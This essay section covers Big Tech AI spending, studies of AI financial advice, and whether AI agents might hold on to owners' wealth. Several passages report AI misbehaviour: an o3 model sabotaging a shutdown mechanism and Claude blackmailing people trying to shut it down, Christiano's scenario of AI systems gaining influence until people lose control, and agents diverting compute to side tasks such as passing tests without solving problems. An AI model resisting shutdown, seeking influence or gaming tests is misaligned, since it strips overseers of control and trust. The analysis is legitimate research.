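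Current profits don't yet reflect much of this risk, because companies deduct the cost of equipment gradually. Meta spent $50.9 billion on equipment in the first half of 2026 but deducted only $12.4 billion for depreciation and amortisation. Some cloud demand also comes from other companies that are spending heavily on AI. Amazon recently signed cloud agreements with Meta and OpenAI, for example, so a fall in AI investment could reduce its cloud revenue just as its new capacity opens. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* is more reassuring, noting that Amazon's orders come from a wide mix of customers rather than a handful of AI laboratories.

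### Rivalry, optimism and ambition

Companies may also be building because they are afraid not to. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to spend $40 billion on data centres. If both build, each gets $30 billion from them in today's money. If only one builds, it gets $100 billion and the other loses $25 billion of its existing business.

Each company does better by building, whatever the other does. If its rival builds, it loses $10 billion by building and $25 billion by not building. If its rival doesn't build, it gains $60 billion by building instead of nothing. Both therefore build and lose $10 billion each. Their managers have served their own shareholders well, but an investor who owned both companies, as most index funds do, would have preferred neither to build.

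Fear of falling behind rivals would fit the similar plans of companies with such different owners. Reuters' *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) describes Meta's spending as an attempt to compete better with OpenAI and Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years but that the opportunity would not wait. But a manager who had found a great investment would say the same, so we can't tell from the remark whether fear or opportunity is driving the spending.

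Overoptimism is harder to judge. The overconfident executives in Malmendier and Tate's work avoid selling shares because they think the market undervalues the company. But Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reported that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, and Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion. This suggests that their managers don't think the shares are especially cheap. The managers could still be too optimistic about AI if investors are too, because the share price would then reflect the same mistake.

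Meta's workforce doesn't fit the usual picture of empire-building. Jensen thought managers liked growth partly because it created posts to promote people into, but Meta says it had 15% fewer employees in September 2026 than a year earlier. Managers might value computing power as much as staff, but nobody has shown that they will accept a poor return to get it. Good projects and fear of rivals therefore explain the spending on data centres better than empire-building does. Reality Labs is a more plausible example of empire-building.

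### Raising money from outsiders

Jensen's theory also implies that the problem should shrink as the cash runs out, because the companies then have to persuade outsiders to fund further investment. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter, in addition to selling shares. Meta's long-term debt rose from $29 billion at the end of 2024 to $81 billion in September 2026. 王 cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that the five companies here and SpaceX, another large builder of data centres, will have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and may not recover until 2029.

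So far, this pressure has affected share prices more than spending plans. Amazon and Alphabet kept their 2026 targets in October, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because of the late deliveries.

Several features of the fundraising also make it a weaker check than the one Jensen had in mind. About $60 billion of Meta's planned share sale will be new shares without votes, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026), so Zuckerberg will keep control. Meta will sell these shares gradually at the market price, so it won't have to win over investors for the whole amount at once. The chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom may buy up to $5 billion of Meta's other shares, but they profit from its spending even if its other shareholders don't. Lenders can also expect Meta's advertising business to repay them whether or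 not its data centres pay off.

The companies have also promised much of their future cash to suppliers. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, about eighteen times its capital spending that quarter, though some are for energy and inventory rather than equipment. Meta had committed to about $825 billion of future spending. Jensen liked debt because it forces managers to pay out future cash, but these contracts force managers to spend it, even if investors later lose confidence.

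### What later evidence could show

The clearest test will come if demand for AI computing grows more slowly than the companies expect. Managers loyal to shareholders would then cancel projects and resume share buybacks, while empire-builders would look for something else to build. If Meta and Alphabet took longer to cut back than Amazon and Microsoft, founder control would look more important than it does now.

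If companies are instead spending because they fear falling behind their rivals, each should raise its spending when a competitor does, even if its own orders haven't changed, and cut it when the competitor cuts. Researchers could look for this pattern in the timing of announcements, although a general rise in demand would also make companies raise spending at the same time.

Jassy forecasts that AWS revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in five to ten years. From the current rate of $184 billion a year, that would take growth of about 18% a year for ten years or 40% a year for five. If growth falls well short, large write-downs of servers would show that the spending was a mistake, but not whether managers had honestly believed it would be profitable. To judge that, it would help to know whether they sold their own shares while their companies were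 building, and whether their pay had risen with the spending.

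## Do AI systems recommend more saving than people want?

About half of adults in recent American and British surveys said they used AI tools for financial guidance. Much of that guidance is about how much to spend now and how much to keep invested, the same choice a board makes about profit. The best evidence so far suggests that people who followed the advice exactly would save more than ordinary patience would lead them to.

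That evidence comes from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), which works out what would happen to people who followed an AI system's advice every year of their adult lives.

### A lifetime of following advice

Choukhmane and colleagues recruited 1,000 American adults online and asked each to write three messages to an AI system, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. The researchers discarded 48 sets of messages that looked machine-written or did not address the topics. Using real people's messages matters because people leave things out, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount when they described their finances.

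The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Their raises, job losses, taxes and pensions follow American data. Each year, every simulated person received a message written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the simulated person's figures in place of the respondent's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replied with up to 200 words of advice, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the advice into dollar amounts. The simulation then added a year of market returns and job changes before the next message.

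In one example, a 26-year-old has $24,380 saved and takes home $62,223 a year. They ask for "ways to go out more and enjoy my life" without sacrificing savings, and say they struggle to justify spending. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatically investing 15% to 25% of pay, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account reserved for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, or 29% of take-home pay.

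That conversion seems to contain a mistake. The savings include $5,400 in cash, which is exactly twelve payments of $450, the middle of the range for the fun account. Counting that money as spending lowers the saving rate to 20%. Choukhmane and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-5.2 gave dollar amounts directly, and lifetime spending was very similar, so errors of this kind probably don't drive the results.

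Much of the advice would help people. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. But the simulated people kept saving long after they had built a cushion. Simulated workers in their early sixties had average savings of about $2.1 million and still spent only about $53,000 of the $60,000 they took home each year.

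### A discount factor above one

To measure how patient the advice was, Choukhmane and colleagues estimated how patient a person who chose to save this much would be. They solved a standard model of lifetime saving for about 24,000 combinations of patience and dislike of risk, then picked the combination that best matched the simulated people's savings during working life and their share of wealth in stocks.

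The table shows the best-fitting discount factors. The last column raises each factor to the power of 30, which gives the weight on wellbeing 30 years from now relative to wellbeing today. The table includes a factor of 0.96, a common assumption in economics, for comparison.

| Source of the advice | Discount factor | Weight on wellbeing in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, survey messages | 1.034 | 2.7 |
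| Gemini 3 Flash, survey messages | 1.054 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, survey messages | 1.032 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2, structured prompt | 0.990 | 0.7 |
| Common assumption | 0.96 | 0.3 |

Saving a dollar because it will grow is normal, and even a person with a discount factor of 0.96 does it if the return is high enough. But a person with a factor of 1.034 would give up as much as 2.7 units of wellbeing today to gain one unit in 30 years, even with no return. The model accounts for the chance of dying separately, so the factor reflects only how much the person cares about the future.

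The effect on spending is easier to picture. In this kind of model, if we leave out risk and tax, planned spending changes each year by:

growth in spending = (discount factor × (1 + return))^(1 ÷ risk aversion) − 1

Risk aversion enters this calculation because the same number measures how much a person dislikes uneven spending over time. A value of 5.3 best fit GPT-5.2's advice. With that value and a safe return of 2%, someone who spends $40,000 this year would plan to be spending about $54,000 a year in 30 years if their discount factor were 1.034, and about $35,500 if it were 0.96.

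### Patience or rules of thumb?

GPT-5.2's retirement advice was even more cautious. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less, in line with a rule many financial advisers use. Even people in the standard model with a factor of 1.034 almost never withdrew so little. That factor was estimated only from savings during working life, so the retirement advice is separate evidence.

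Suppose a woman retires at 65 with $1 million and keeps half of it in stocks. The simulation assumes she earns an average of about 4.1% a year after tax and inflation. If she withdraws 4%, or $40,000, a year, she will on average die with the million intact. If her returns were steady and she knew she would die at 90, she could spend about $65,000 a year and leave nothing. Uncertain returns justify some caution, but the standard model accounts for them, and its retirees still withdrew more than 4%.

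GPT-5.2 also gave advice that a patient person wouldn't follow. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the spending it recommended fell by about as much. Unemployed people in their forties had average savings of almost $490,000, yet spent about $21,500 a year out of benefits of about $22,800. A patient saver would draw on her savings in such a year, since that is partly what they are for. In the standard model, spending barely fell after a job loss.

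This looks more like a habit of telling people to live within their income and leave their savings alone than like patience. The advice also seems to follow rules of thumb, since 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. The discount factor above one is therefore best read as a measure of how much money the advice holds back, and only loosely as the model's own preference, though the saver is equally worse off either way.

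### Why the advice might aim high

Choukhmane and colleagues suggest two explanations. The advice may allow for people who want to leave money to their children, though respondents rarely mentioned this motive. Or it may be paternalistic, setting a high target because people usually fall short of their targets. If an adviser wants a client to save 14% of her pay and expects her to manage two thirds of what he recommends, he should tell her to save 21%. Such an adviser would resemble the guardian who overrides an impatient owner for the owner's good.

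The second explanation fits young people better than older ones. A worker with $2 million has plainly not fallen short, so there is no reason to keep setting her a target that assumes she has. GPT-5.2 also received each message separately, with no record of whether the person had followed earlier advice, so any allowance for people falling short would have to apply to everyone.

The structured prompt listed the client's exact income and balances, set out expected returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in lifetime planning. It also said that the client was single and did not care about wealth after death. With this prompt, the discount factor fell to 0.990, retirees withdrew more, and spending fell less after a job loss. Adding only the financial details to the survey messages made little difference, so the instructions and stated goals probably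 account for most of the improvement. The study doesn't show how much of it came from the line about wealth after death.

People may be able to get less cautious advice by saying what they want, but few do, and the average description of a person's finances was 43 words long. GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of income when a message mentioned financial hardship, and about 4 points more when it mentioned inflation or a possible recession. Even when the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended spending for the year typically varied by about $3,200 around its average.

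The study compares the advice with a standard model and with what respondents had already saved, neither of which directly shows what people want. Low savings are a poor guide because many people would like to have saved more. The result is strongest for retirees and the unemployed, who were told to leave large sums untouched with no stated reason.

Choukhmane and colleagues also stress that they studied the effects of following the advice, which may differ from the effects of receiving it. A person who saves half of what GPT-5.2 recommends might end up saving a sensible amount. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from Moss, Wegner and Zechman (2026) that customers of an AI investment adviser act on its recommendations, and that those who intervened more earned worse returns for the risk they took. That evidence concerns how people invest. None of these studies follows an AI agent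 that has held someone's real money for years.

The assumption that clients follow advice perfectly would be close to the truth for an agent that could move the money itself. A margin that makes sense when clients save less than advised would then cause oversaving. The client would also have to notice the problem and change the agent's instructions, whereas a client who only receives advice can ignore it and keep control of her money.

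The advisers gained nothing from their advice, because the money was simulated and nobody earned a fee on the balances. GPT-5.2 mentioned Vanguard's products in 7% of its answers, but nothing in the study suggests that anyone paid for that. Models from two companies gave similar advice, and neither company had a stake in how much the simulated people saved. By this reference's definition, that is excess patience without capture, which is closer to the honest mistake of a manager who overestimates his projects than to empire-building. But an adviser paid a percentage of savings could give the same advice and profit from it, so we can't infer an adviser's motive from how much saving it recommends.

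### Money sooner or later

Other researchers have asked AI models to choose between money now and money later. These tests are simpler, but they measure the choices a model makes for itself, which may differ from its advice to others.

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, put 14 questions from an international survey to seven models, 100 times each, and compared the typical answers with those of people in 53 countries. The models were five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company. Two of the questions asked how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. If X is the one-year answer and Y the ten-year answer, then:

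long-run discount factor = (X ÷ Y)^(1/9)

The nine is the number of years between the two payments. A second number, present bias, measures any extra discount the person applies to everything that isn't immediate. It equals 100 ÷ (long-run discount factor × X), and a value below one means the person favours the present.

Erdem and Ashok report long-run discount factors above one for four models, and a present-bias factor of 1.13 for Gemini, which means it gives extra weight to delayed rewards. They interpret both results as signs of weak reasoning rather than great patience.

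The first result is hard to reconcile with the paper's published answers. By its formula, a factor above one means that a model's answer was a smaller sum for money after ten years than for money after one. But the models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten, which implies long-run factors between about 0.88 and 0.97. Unless the factors were calculated from something other than these medians, the result looks like an error.

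The comparison with people is more reliable, and on this evidence the models look much more patient than most people. The median amount required to wait one year was $200 across the 53 countries and seven models together, and $105 among the models alone. For a ten-year wait, the medians were $1,000 and $259.

Even that may not be patience. The models may have calculated a return, although the questions told them no calculation was needed. At 10% interest, $100 grows to $259 in ten years, and at 12% it grows to $310, the highest answer any model typically gave. Someone who can invest at 10% should ask for $259 however impatient she is, because she can take the $100 and invest it, or borrow against the later payment.

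*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used much smaller sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The researchers gave 12 models a list of such choices and asked where each would first switch to the later payment. They then repeated the questions after telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or to answer as an AI, a woman, a person in Iran, a finance minister or someone living through a disaster.

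The test could only produce discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so it could not have shown a factor above one. It is better evidence of whether models follow instructions. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, a small model from xAI, clearly chose later payments when told to be future-oriented and earlier ones when told to be present-oriented. GPT-4o's choices sometimes shifted the opposite way. Some models gave the same answer in every trial, and others answered almost at random.

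The two models that followed instructions also leaned towards later payments when told to answer as an AI. If they did the same with real money, an agent with no instructions about timing might start out more patient than its owner. But both models shifted towards earlier payments in the disaster scenario, so an owner could probably correct the tendency by explaining her situation. This would have been harder with the other ten models.

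Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) designed the "Patience versus Impatience" test in *EconEvals* to deal with this kind of inconsistency. It asks a model single questions about money at different times and assumes no right answer. Each model gets a score for how it trades off patience against impatience, and two more scores that show whether the first is meaningful. The reliability score measures whether the model's choices are consistent. The competency score measures whether the model can do the same kind of task when it has one clear goal, because a model that can't compare the payments correctly isn't expressing a preference between them.

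Fish and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Newer models generally scored higher on reliability and competency, and most of the recent ones scored well on both. The researchers also tried 36 wordings of the patience question and found that the wording had little effect on the result.

This seems to contradict Mazyaki and colleagues, who found most of their models erratic or rigid. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference, since many of their 12 were small or built without step-by-step reasoning. If such a model gave scattered answers in Fish and colleagues' test, it would get a low reliability score, and its patience score would deserve little weight.

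It is compatible with the fall from 1.034 to 0.990 when Choukhmane and colleagues used a structured prompt, because adding facts and goals is different from rewording a question. A model can answer 36 versions of the same question consistently and still change its advice when told that the client doesn't want to leave an inheritance, as a good adviser would.

### Instructions or past choices?

If an AI agent shouldn't rely on its own default, it has to learn how patient its owner is, either from what she tells it or from what she has done before. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 American adults, though for attitudes to risk rather than saving.

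Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 only the person's first 13 choices and another copy only the written instructions, then had both predict the new choices. Some people received bonus payments based on the agents' picks, so they had a reason to write clearly.

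The agent that saw past choices was right 74% of the time, against 71% for the one with written instructions. Over 13 decisions, that is a difference of less than half a decision. The results were similar with GPT-5.4. The first agent needed only two past choices to match the one with instructions.

When Ellis and Huang had an AI system write the instructions instead, the agent that received them did about as well as the one given past choices. People apparently knew their preferences well enough to act on them but had trouble putting them into words. About half were easier to predict from their choices and a quarter from their instructions, but when they had to pick one of the two agents, they chose the better one no more often than chance.

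The result may not hold for saving. A person's choices between lotteries are a fair guide to the risks she wants to take, but she may regret her past spending. Suppose a 45-year-old with $5,000 in the bank wants an agent to help her save. If it learned only from her bank statements, it would conclude that she cares little about the future and let her go on spending. Her instructions would be a better guide, even if she wrote them badly. But both might be poor guides for a retiree who has always spent less than she could afford, because her records would show extreme caution and she might ask only for sensible advice.

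## Would AI agents have reasons to hold on to their owners' wealth?

Unlike the AI advisers in those tests, an agent that manages someone's real money, or the company that runs it, might gain from a larger balance. Researchers disagree about how much the economics of managers and shareholders can help us judge the danger that such an agent would hold on to its owner's money.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described how people could lose control of the economy without any single disaster. Companies can use trial and error to train an AI system to raise anything they can measure quickly, such as reported profit, but not to help someone work out what she really wants. Christiano expected the measurable goals to prevail as AI systems took over more decisions. For example, advisers would convince investors that their money was achieving something when it wasn't. He also thought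 that some systems would seek influence for its own sake, as growth-obsessed companies already do, and that people might eventually be unable to regain control.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents. Agents can earn agency rents, the extra they get because nobody else sees everything they know and do. Hanson expected these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent earns an owner $100 and keeps $10, an abler agent that earns $200 should keep about $20, which leaves the owner with $180 instead of $90. The owner would be worse off only if the abler agent kept more than $110, and Hanson knew of no research that predicts this. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are still modest. He asked readers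 to imagine a rich twelve-year-old choosing someone to manage her fortune, and doubted that she would do worse with cleverer candidates.

Hanson's claim depends heavily on the condition "all else equal". He lists things that make agents harder to control, including hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate with one another. Several of these may come with greater ability. For example, the child will probably find a brilliant adviser's decisions harder to check than an ordinary one's.

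Two researchers replied to Hanson in 2020, after consulting Christiano and several economists. Christiano had told them that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. In it, the loss comes later, once AI systems have accumulated ordinary rents for long enough to have more influence than people do.

An agent that keeps only a small share of its owner's returns could still end up richer than she is. Suppose an owner has $100 million that earns 10% a year. Her agent keeps a tenth of the return, which is 1% of her wealth, and she spends 5% of her wealth, so it grows by 4% a year. The agent spends nothing and reinvests what it keeps at 10%. After 35 years, she has about $395 million, almost four times what she started with, but the agent has about $403 million, which is more than half of the total. Hanson could therefore be right about the size of the rents and Christiano about the loss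 of influence.

The agent in this example can own things, which today's AI agents can't. Many of today's agents also stop running when a task ends and carry nothing forward. Hanson considered it a well-known worry that paid AIs might save and come to own most capital, and he saw this worry as separate from Christiano's.

The 2020 reply also argued that economists' models transfer poorly to AI. In nearly all of them, the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out the unpleasant surprises that worry many AI researchers. The reply reports that a long search found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its results greatly, and most models assume that a court will enforce the contract. The reply originally claimed that agents inevitably extract some rents, but this was corrected after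 a reader pointed out that an agent earns none in a standard model where the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

A defender of Hanson's view answered that ordinary principals often don't know what their agents could do, so economists could already have modelled this if it explained much. That is a fair point about ordinary agents. Proportional rents are a reasonable first guess for an AI agent that pays bills or rebalances a portfolio, since the owner can check the result, but a much weaker one for an agent that understands options the owner has never thought of.

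Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that agency theory applies to AI agents. They illustrate the theory with a mine owner who can't see whether his worker is working hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the mine yields $500. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the mine brings in $1,000 on average. If the owner pays him $100 for each find, he works hard and the owner makes about $1,433 on average after paying the bonus.

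Bonuses work because workers want money. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that an AI agent may not. A developer could build an agent that cares about its own finances, but this would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are supposed to solve. Kolt also thinks that AI agents' failures often come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. If so, AI agents may resemble overconfident managers more than empire-builders.

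### Managers and AI agents compared

The table compares the two on the features that matter most for retained wealth. The last column covers only the claims about AI agents.

| | Manager | AI agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from size | Higher pay, more staff and more power | No pay or status, though training might leave it with a tendency to gather resources | Conjecture |
| Hidden information | Knows the projects better than shareholders do | Works from material the owner hasn't read, by reasoning she can't fully inspect | Evidence |
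| Horizon | Often leaves before long projects pay off | Has no retirement date, and may have no memory of earlier decisions | Evidence about current systems, conjecture about the effect on saving |
| Career | Wants promotion and a good next job | Has no career to advance or protect | Evidence about current systems |
| Replaceability | A board can dismiss him, at some cost | The owner can switch, if she can move her money | Mostly conjecture |
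| Shared errors | Managers differ, though a whole industry can go wrong together | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes | Some evidence from advice, conjecture about agents that hold money |

Jensen's theory depends on managers gaining from the size of their firms, and this is the weakest part of the case that AI agents would hold on to their owners' wealth. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that we know too little about AI agents to assume they behave like people. They cite one study in which language models made choices much like those of the rational agents in economics textbooks, and another that cast doubt on whether the models' preferences were stable or easy to steer. Developers train agents towards a goal but can't be sure which goal the agents end up with.

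The most relevant evidence on motives comes from staged tests. Hadfield and Koh report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off, and that Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. An agent that resists shutdown might also resist giving up the money it manages, because it needs resources to keep running. But neither test involved asking an agent to return a client's savings.

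AI agents may avoid some of the failings of human managers. Developers can, at least in principle, design an agent that doesn't dislike work as most people do, so it may not share a manager's reason for keeping an old plant open to avoid a fight. It also has no subordinates waiting for promotion. But a habit of caution like GPT-5.2's can lead an agent to hold money back just as effectively as a motive would. Fear of dismissal also restrains at least some managers, and an agent without a career has no reason to feel it.

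The owner's problem with hidden information is more certain. Rauba and colleagues give three sources of it. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and whoever supervises it hasn't necessarily seen that text. Nobody can read its decision rule from the billions of numbers that make it up. Its explanation of a decision may leave out much of the reasoning behind it. But an owner can keep a complete record of every payment her agent makes or refuses, which is more than most shareholders know about a manager.

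Shared errors could matter more for AI agents than for managers. Suppose a million retirees each have an agent that gets the year's withdrawal wrong by $5,000. If each agent is equally likely to pay too much or too little, independently of the others, the mistakes mostly cancel out and the total error is typically around $5 million. If the agents all run on the same model and all pay too little, the total error is $5 billion. Each retiree is harmed as much in either case, but only the second could noticeably reduce what shops sell or push up share prices. Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about AI agents that shop for people. The agents' mistakes leave prices undistorted only if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

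### The company that runs the agent

A company usually provides the AI agent, and the company's motives are much less speculative than the agent's own. If the company charges 1% of assets a year, every $10,000 that a client doesn't withdraw brings it another $100 a year. If the money grows by 5% a year after the fee, the company collects about $3,300 from it over 20 years.

Under such fees the company earns more when its clients do, as defenders often point out, but this incentive is weak. If the company raises the return on $10,000 by one percentage point for a year, the client gains $100 and the next year's fee rises by $1. Persuading her not to withdraw the $10,000 raises that fee by $100.

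Suppose the retiree with $1 million in the earlier example earns her 4.1% return after paying a 1% fee. If she withdraws $40,000 a year until she dies at 90, the company collects about $250,000 in fees. If she spends the $65,000 a year she could afford, it collects about $150,000. The company could end up with an overly cautious agent without asking for one, by noticing that the cautious version brings in more money and leaving it alone, or by testing two versions and keeping the more profitable one. A flat monthly fee would remove most of this incentive, although the company would still want to keep her as a customer.

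*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chain of delegation in which a client hires a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI system. The manager is therefore the client's agent and the AI system's principal. Kurz and colleagues assume that the system has no interests of its own and maximises the objective it is given, so a conflict of interest can arise only from the manager's instructions or from information the system lacks.

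They propose writing the conflict into the objective, where a reviewer can see it. After ruling out any option that breaks the law or the client's mandate, or that leaves either party worse off than an agreed reference service, the system picks the option with the highest:

score = λ × value to the client + (1 − λ) × value to the manager

Here λ is a weight between zero and one. The system will accept a loss to the client only if the manager gains at least λ ÷ (1 − λ) times as much. If λ is 0.5, the manager has to gain at least as much as the client loses, and if λ is 0.95, at least nineteen times as much.

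Their cases are about which portfolio and level of service a client should get, but the formula also applies to withdrawals. Suppose a client asks for €10,000, and leaving the money invested would cost her the equivalent of €60 and earn the manager €100 in fees. With a weight of 0.5, the system advises her to leave it invested, but with a weight of 0.95, it advises her to take the money. The advice is confident either way, and she can't tell from it which weight the system used.

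Even a high weight on the client's outcome can mislead, because its effect depends on the units. If the system measures the client's outcome in hundreds of thousands of euros and the manager's in thousands, weights of 0.95 for the client and 0.05 for the manager make one euro for the manager count as much as about five for the client.

Kurz and colleagues tried the approach on eight decisions for four invented clients, using real exchange rates and bond yields. In six of them, the system chose a higher tier of service than was best for the client. This cost the clients between €1,178 and €2,264 each and gained the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. When the researchers changed the weight that reached the system, four choices changed, although the system followed its instructions exactly. When they left out what clients owed, two of the resulting plans broke the limits on ready cash and would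 have unintentionally tied up too much of those clients' money.

Kurz and colleagues argue against telling the system to consider only the client, because the manager's interests would then affect which options are offered, where no reviewer would see them. They suggest recording how much the client loses by each decision, and sending the policy back for revision unless she gets an unrecorded benefit at least as large. This is sensible but untested, since the clients, their preferences and the manager's costs were all invented.

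### An agent with a task of its own

Competition might restrain a disloyal agent even if its owner can't. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, examines when it would. Each company in the model gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and a task that only the agent values, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. It chooses the division that maximises:

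expected share of profit kept × profit from useful work + value of the side task

The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. Useful work needs both AI and human labour. Each additional unit of capacity adds less than the one before, both in useful work and in the side task.

Prices discourage agents from diverting capacity. When agents throughout the economy divert more of it, companies have less useful AI work for people to combine with their own, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Each agent also cares about its company's profit, so it has a reason to stop diverting. With Pinter's illustrative values, an extra unit of useful work is worth 74% more when agents divert half of all capacity than when they divert none.

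Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that the more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely the economy is to lose part of its output, as might happen if agents attacked other companies' systems. The loss reduces profits but leaves the value of the side task unchanged. In the same illustration, the loss destroys 99% of output, and its probability reaches 92% if agents divert half their capacity. An extra unit of useful work is then worth 84% less to an agent than without any diversion. An agent that expects the others to divert therefore has less reason to do useful work itself.

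This can lead to more than one outcome from the same starting point. Pinter's illustration has three levels of diversion at which every agent's choice is the best response to the others' choices. The last column is calculated from his values.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the shared loss | People's expected income, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 16% |
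| 87% | 99% | 1.5% |

The middle outcome is unstable, since a small error in what agents expect moves the economy towards one of the others.

Pinter chose these values to show that several outcomes are possible, not to make a forecast. For something closer to a forecast, he asked each of four AI models three times for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the chance of a shared loss is at most 1.3%. In some of their more pessimistic scenarios, that chance is 68% or 83%. AI models' guesses about how AI agents behave are weak evidence, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

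Pinter also considers the case where one company runs agents for many others. If that company controlled a large share of all agents, it would take into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive. It would also take into account that diversion puts all its clients' profits at risk, which makes it less attractive. Either effect can be larger, so concentrating agents under one company could make things better or worse.

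The model is about diversion, not saving. Its agents never build up wealth, and in the multi-period version households do the saving. Prices restrain the agents in the model, but they probably wouldn't restrain an agent that holds back money to earn a fee in the same way. If many agents save too much, the return on savings will tend to fall, which should make saving less attractive to their owners. But a fall from 5% to 3% would cut the next year's 1% fee on $10,000 only from $105 to $103.

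### Which corporate checks could carry over?

Payouts fixed in advance should suit a personal agent better than a company. A company may struggle to replace money it has paid out, but a saver who receives more than she needs can put it back. She could tell her agent to pay her $5,000 on the first of every month unless she says otherwise, so that holding money back requires her consent each time. Taxes and penalties on early withdrawals make such payouts costly from some accounts. They would also defeat the purpose for someone who hired the agent to protect her from her own impatience.

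An owner's claim on her assets is probably the most useful check. If the account is in her name and the bank has to pay her whether or not the agent agrees, the agent can only advise her against a withdrawal. She is better off than a shareholder, who can't demand her share of the company's cash. She loses that advantage if the agent puts her money into a fund that restricts withdrawals, or if it alone holds the passwords.

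Replacing an AI agent should be easier than replacing a chief executive, but it may change less. The agent loses nothing if the owner dismisses it, though the company that runs it loses her fees. If competing services run on the same model, or on models with similar habits, like those in the lifetime simulations, she may get the same advice from the next agent.

Audits face the difficulties that Kolt describes. An agent can act too fast and too often for people to follow, and people may be unable to judge an investment decision when the agent makes it. A second AI system could watch the first, but it might have the same flaws. In Pinter's model, when every company spends more on checking its agents, useful work expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly offsets the benefit of checking. He finds that people gain if companies move a little of their spending from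 AI capacity to checking, but not always if they simply check more.

An auditor could more easily test only whether a fee affects withdrawals. She could give two copies of the agent the same client, tell one that its company charges 1% of assets and the other that its company charges a flat fee, and compare their advice over thousands of requests. A board can't run this test on a chief executive. But the test would find no difference if the company had chosen a cautious model because it was profitable, since both copies would be equally cautious. To detect this, the auditor would also have to compare the advice with what clients had asked for.

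### If machines did all the work

An agent's saving habits would matter far more if people no longer earned wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel worked out what might happen to wealth if AI and robots could do every job. They started from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Like most economists, they think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose.

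If machines no longer needed workers, almost all income would go to the owners of capital, and people who had spent their wealth couldn't rebuild it by working. Suppose two families each start with $1 million that earns 10% a year, and one spends 2% of its wealth each year while the other spends 6%. After 50 years, the thriftier family has $46.9 million and the other has $7.1 million. After a century, the thriftier family owns about 98% of their combined wealth.

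Trammell and Patel conclude that wealth would go to the people who start out richest, save the most, invest for long-run growth and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Family trusts already provide some of that commitment, and AI agents might provide more, because an AI agent may be easier to bind to a policy than a person is. A founder could leave her fortune to an agent with instructions never to let her descendants spend more than 2% of it a year. The agent would be doing what its owner wanted, but her descendants would have to live with a saving policy they hadn't chosen.

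In such a world, an agent's default saving rate could help decide who owns the economy. An owner who cares about her family's share of the world's wealth would have good reason to want an agent that holds money back, but one who cares about how well her family lives would have less. In the example, the family that spends 6% lives better than the other for the first 29 years, while still getting richer every year.

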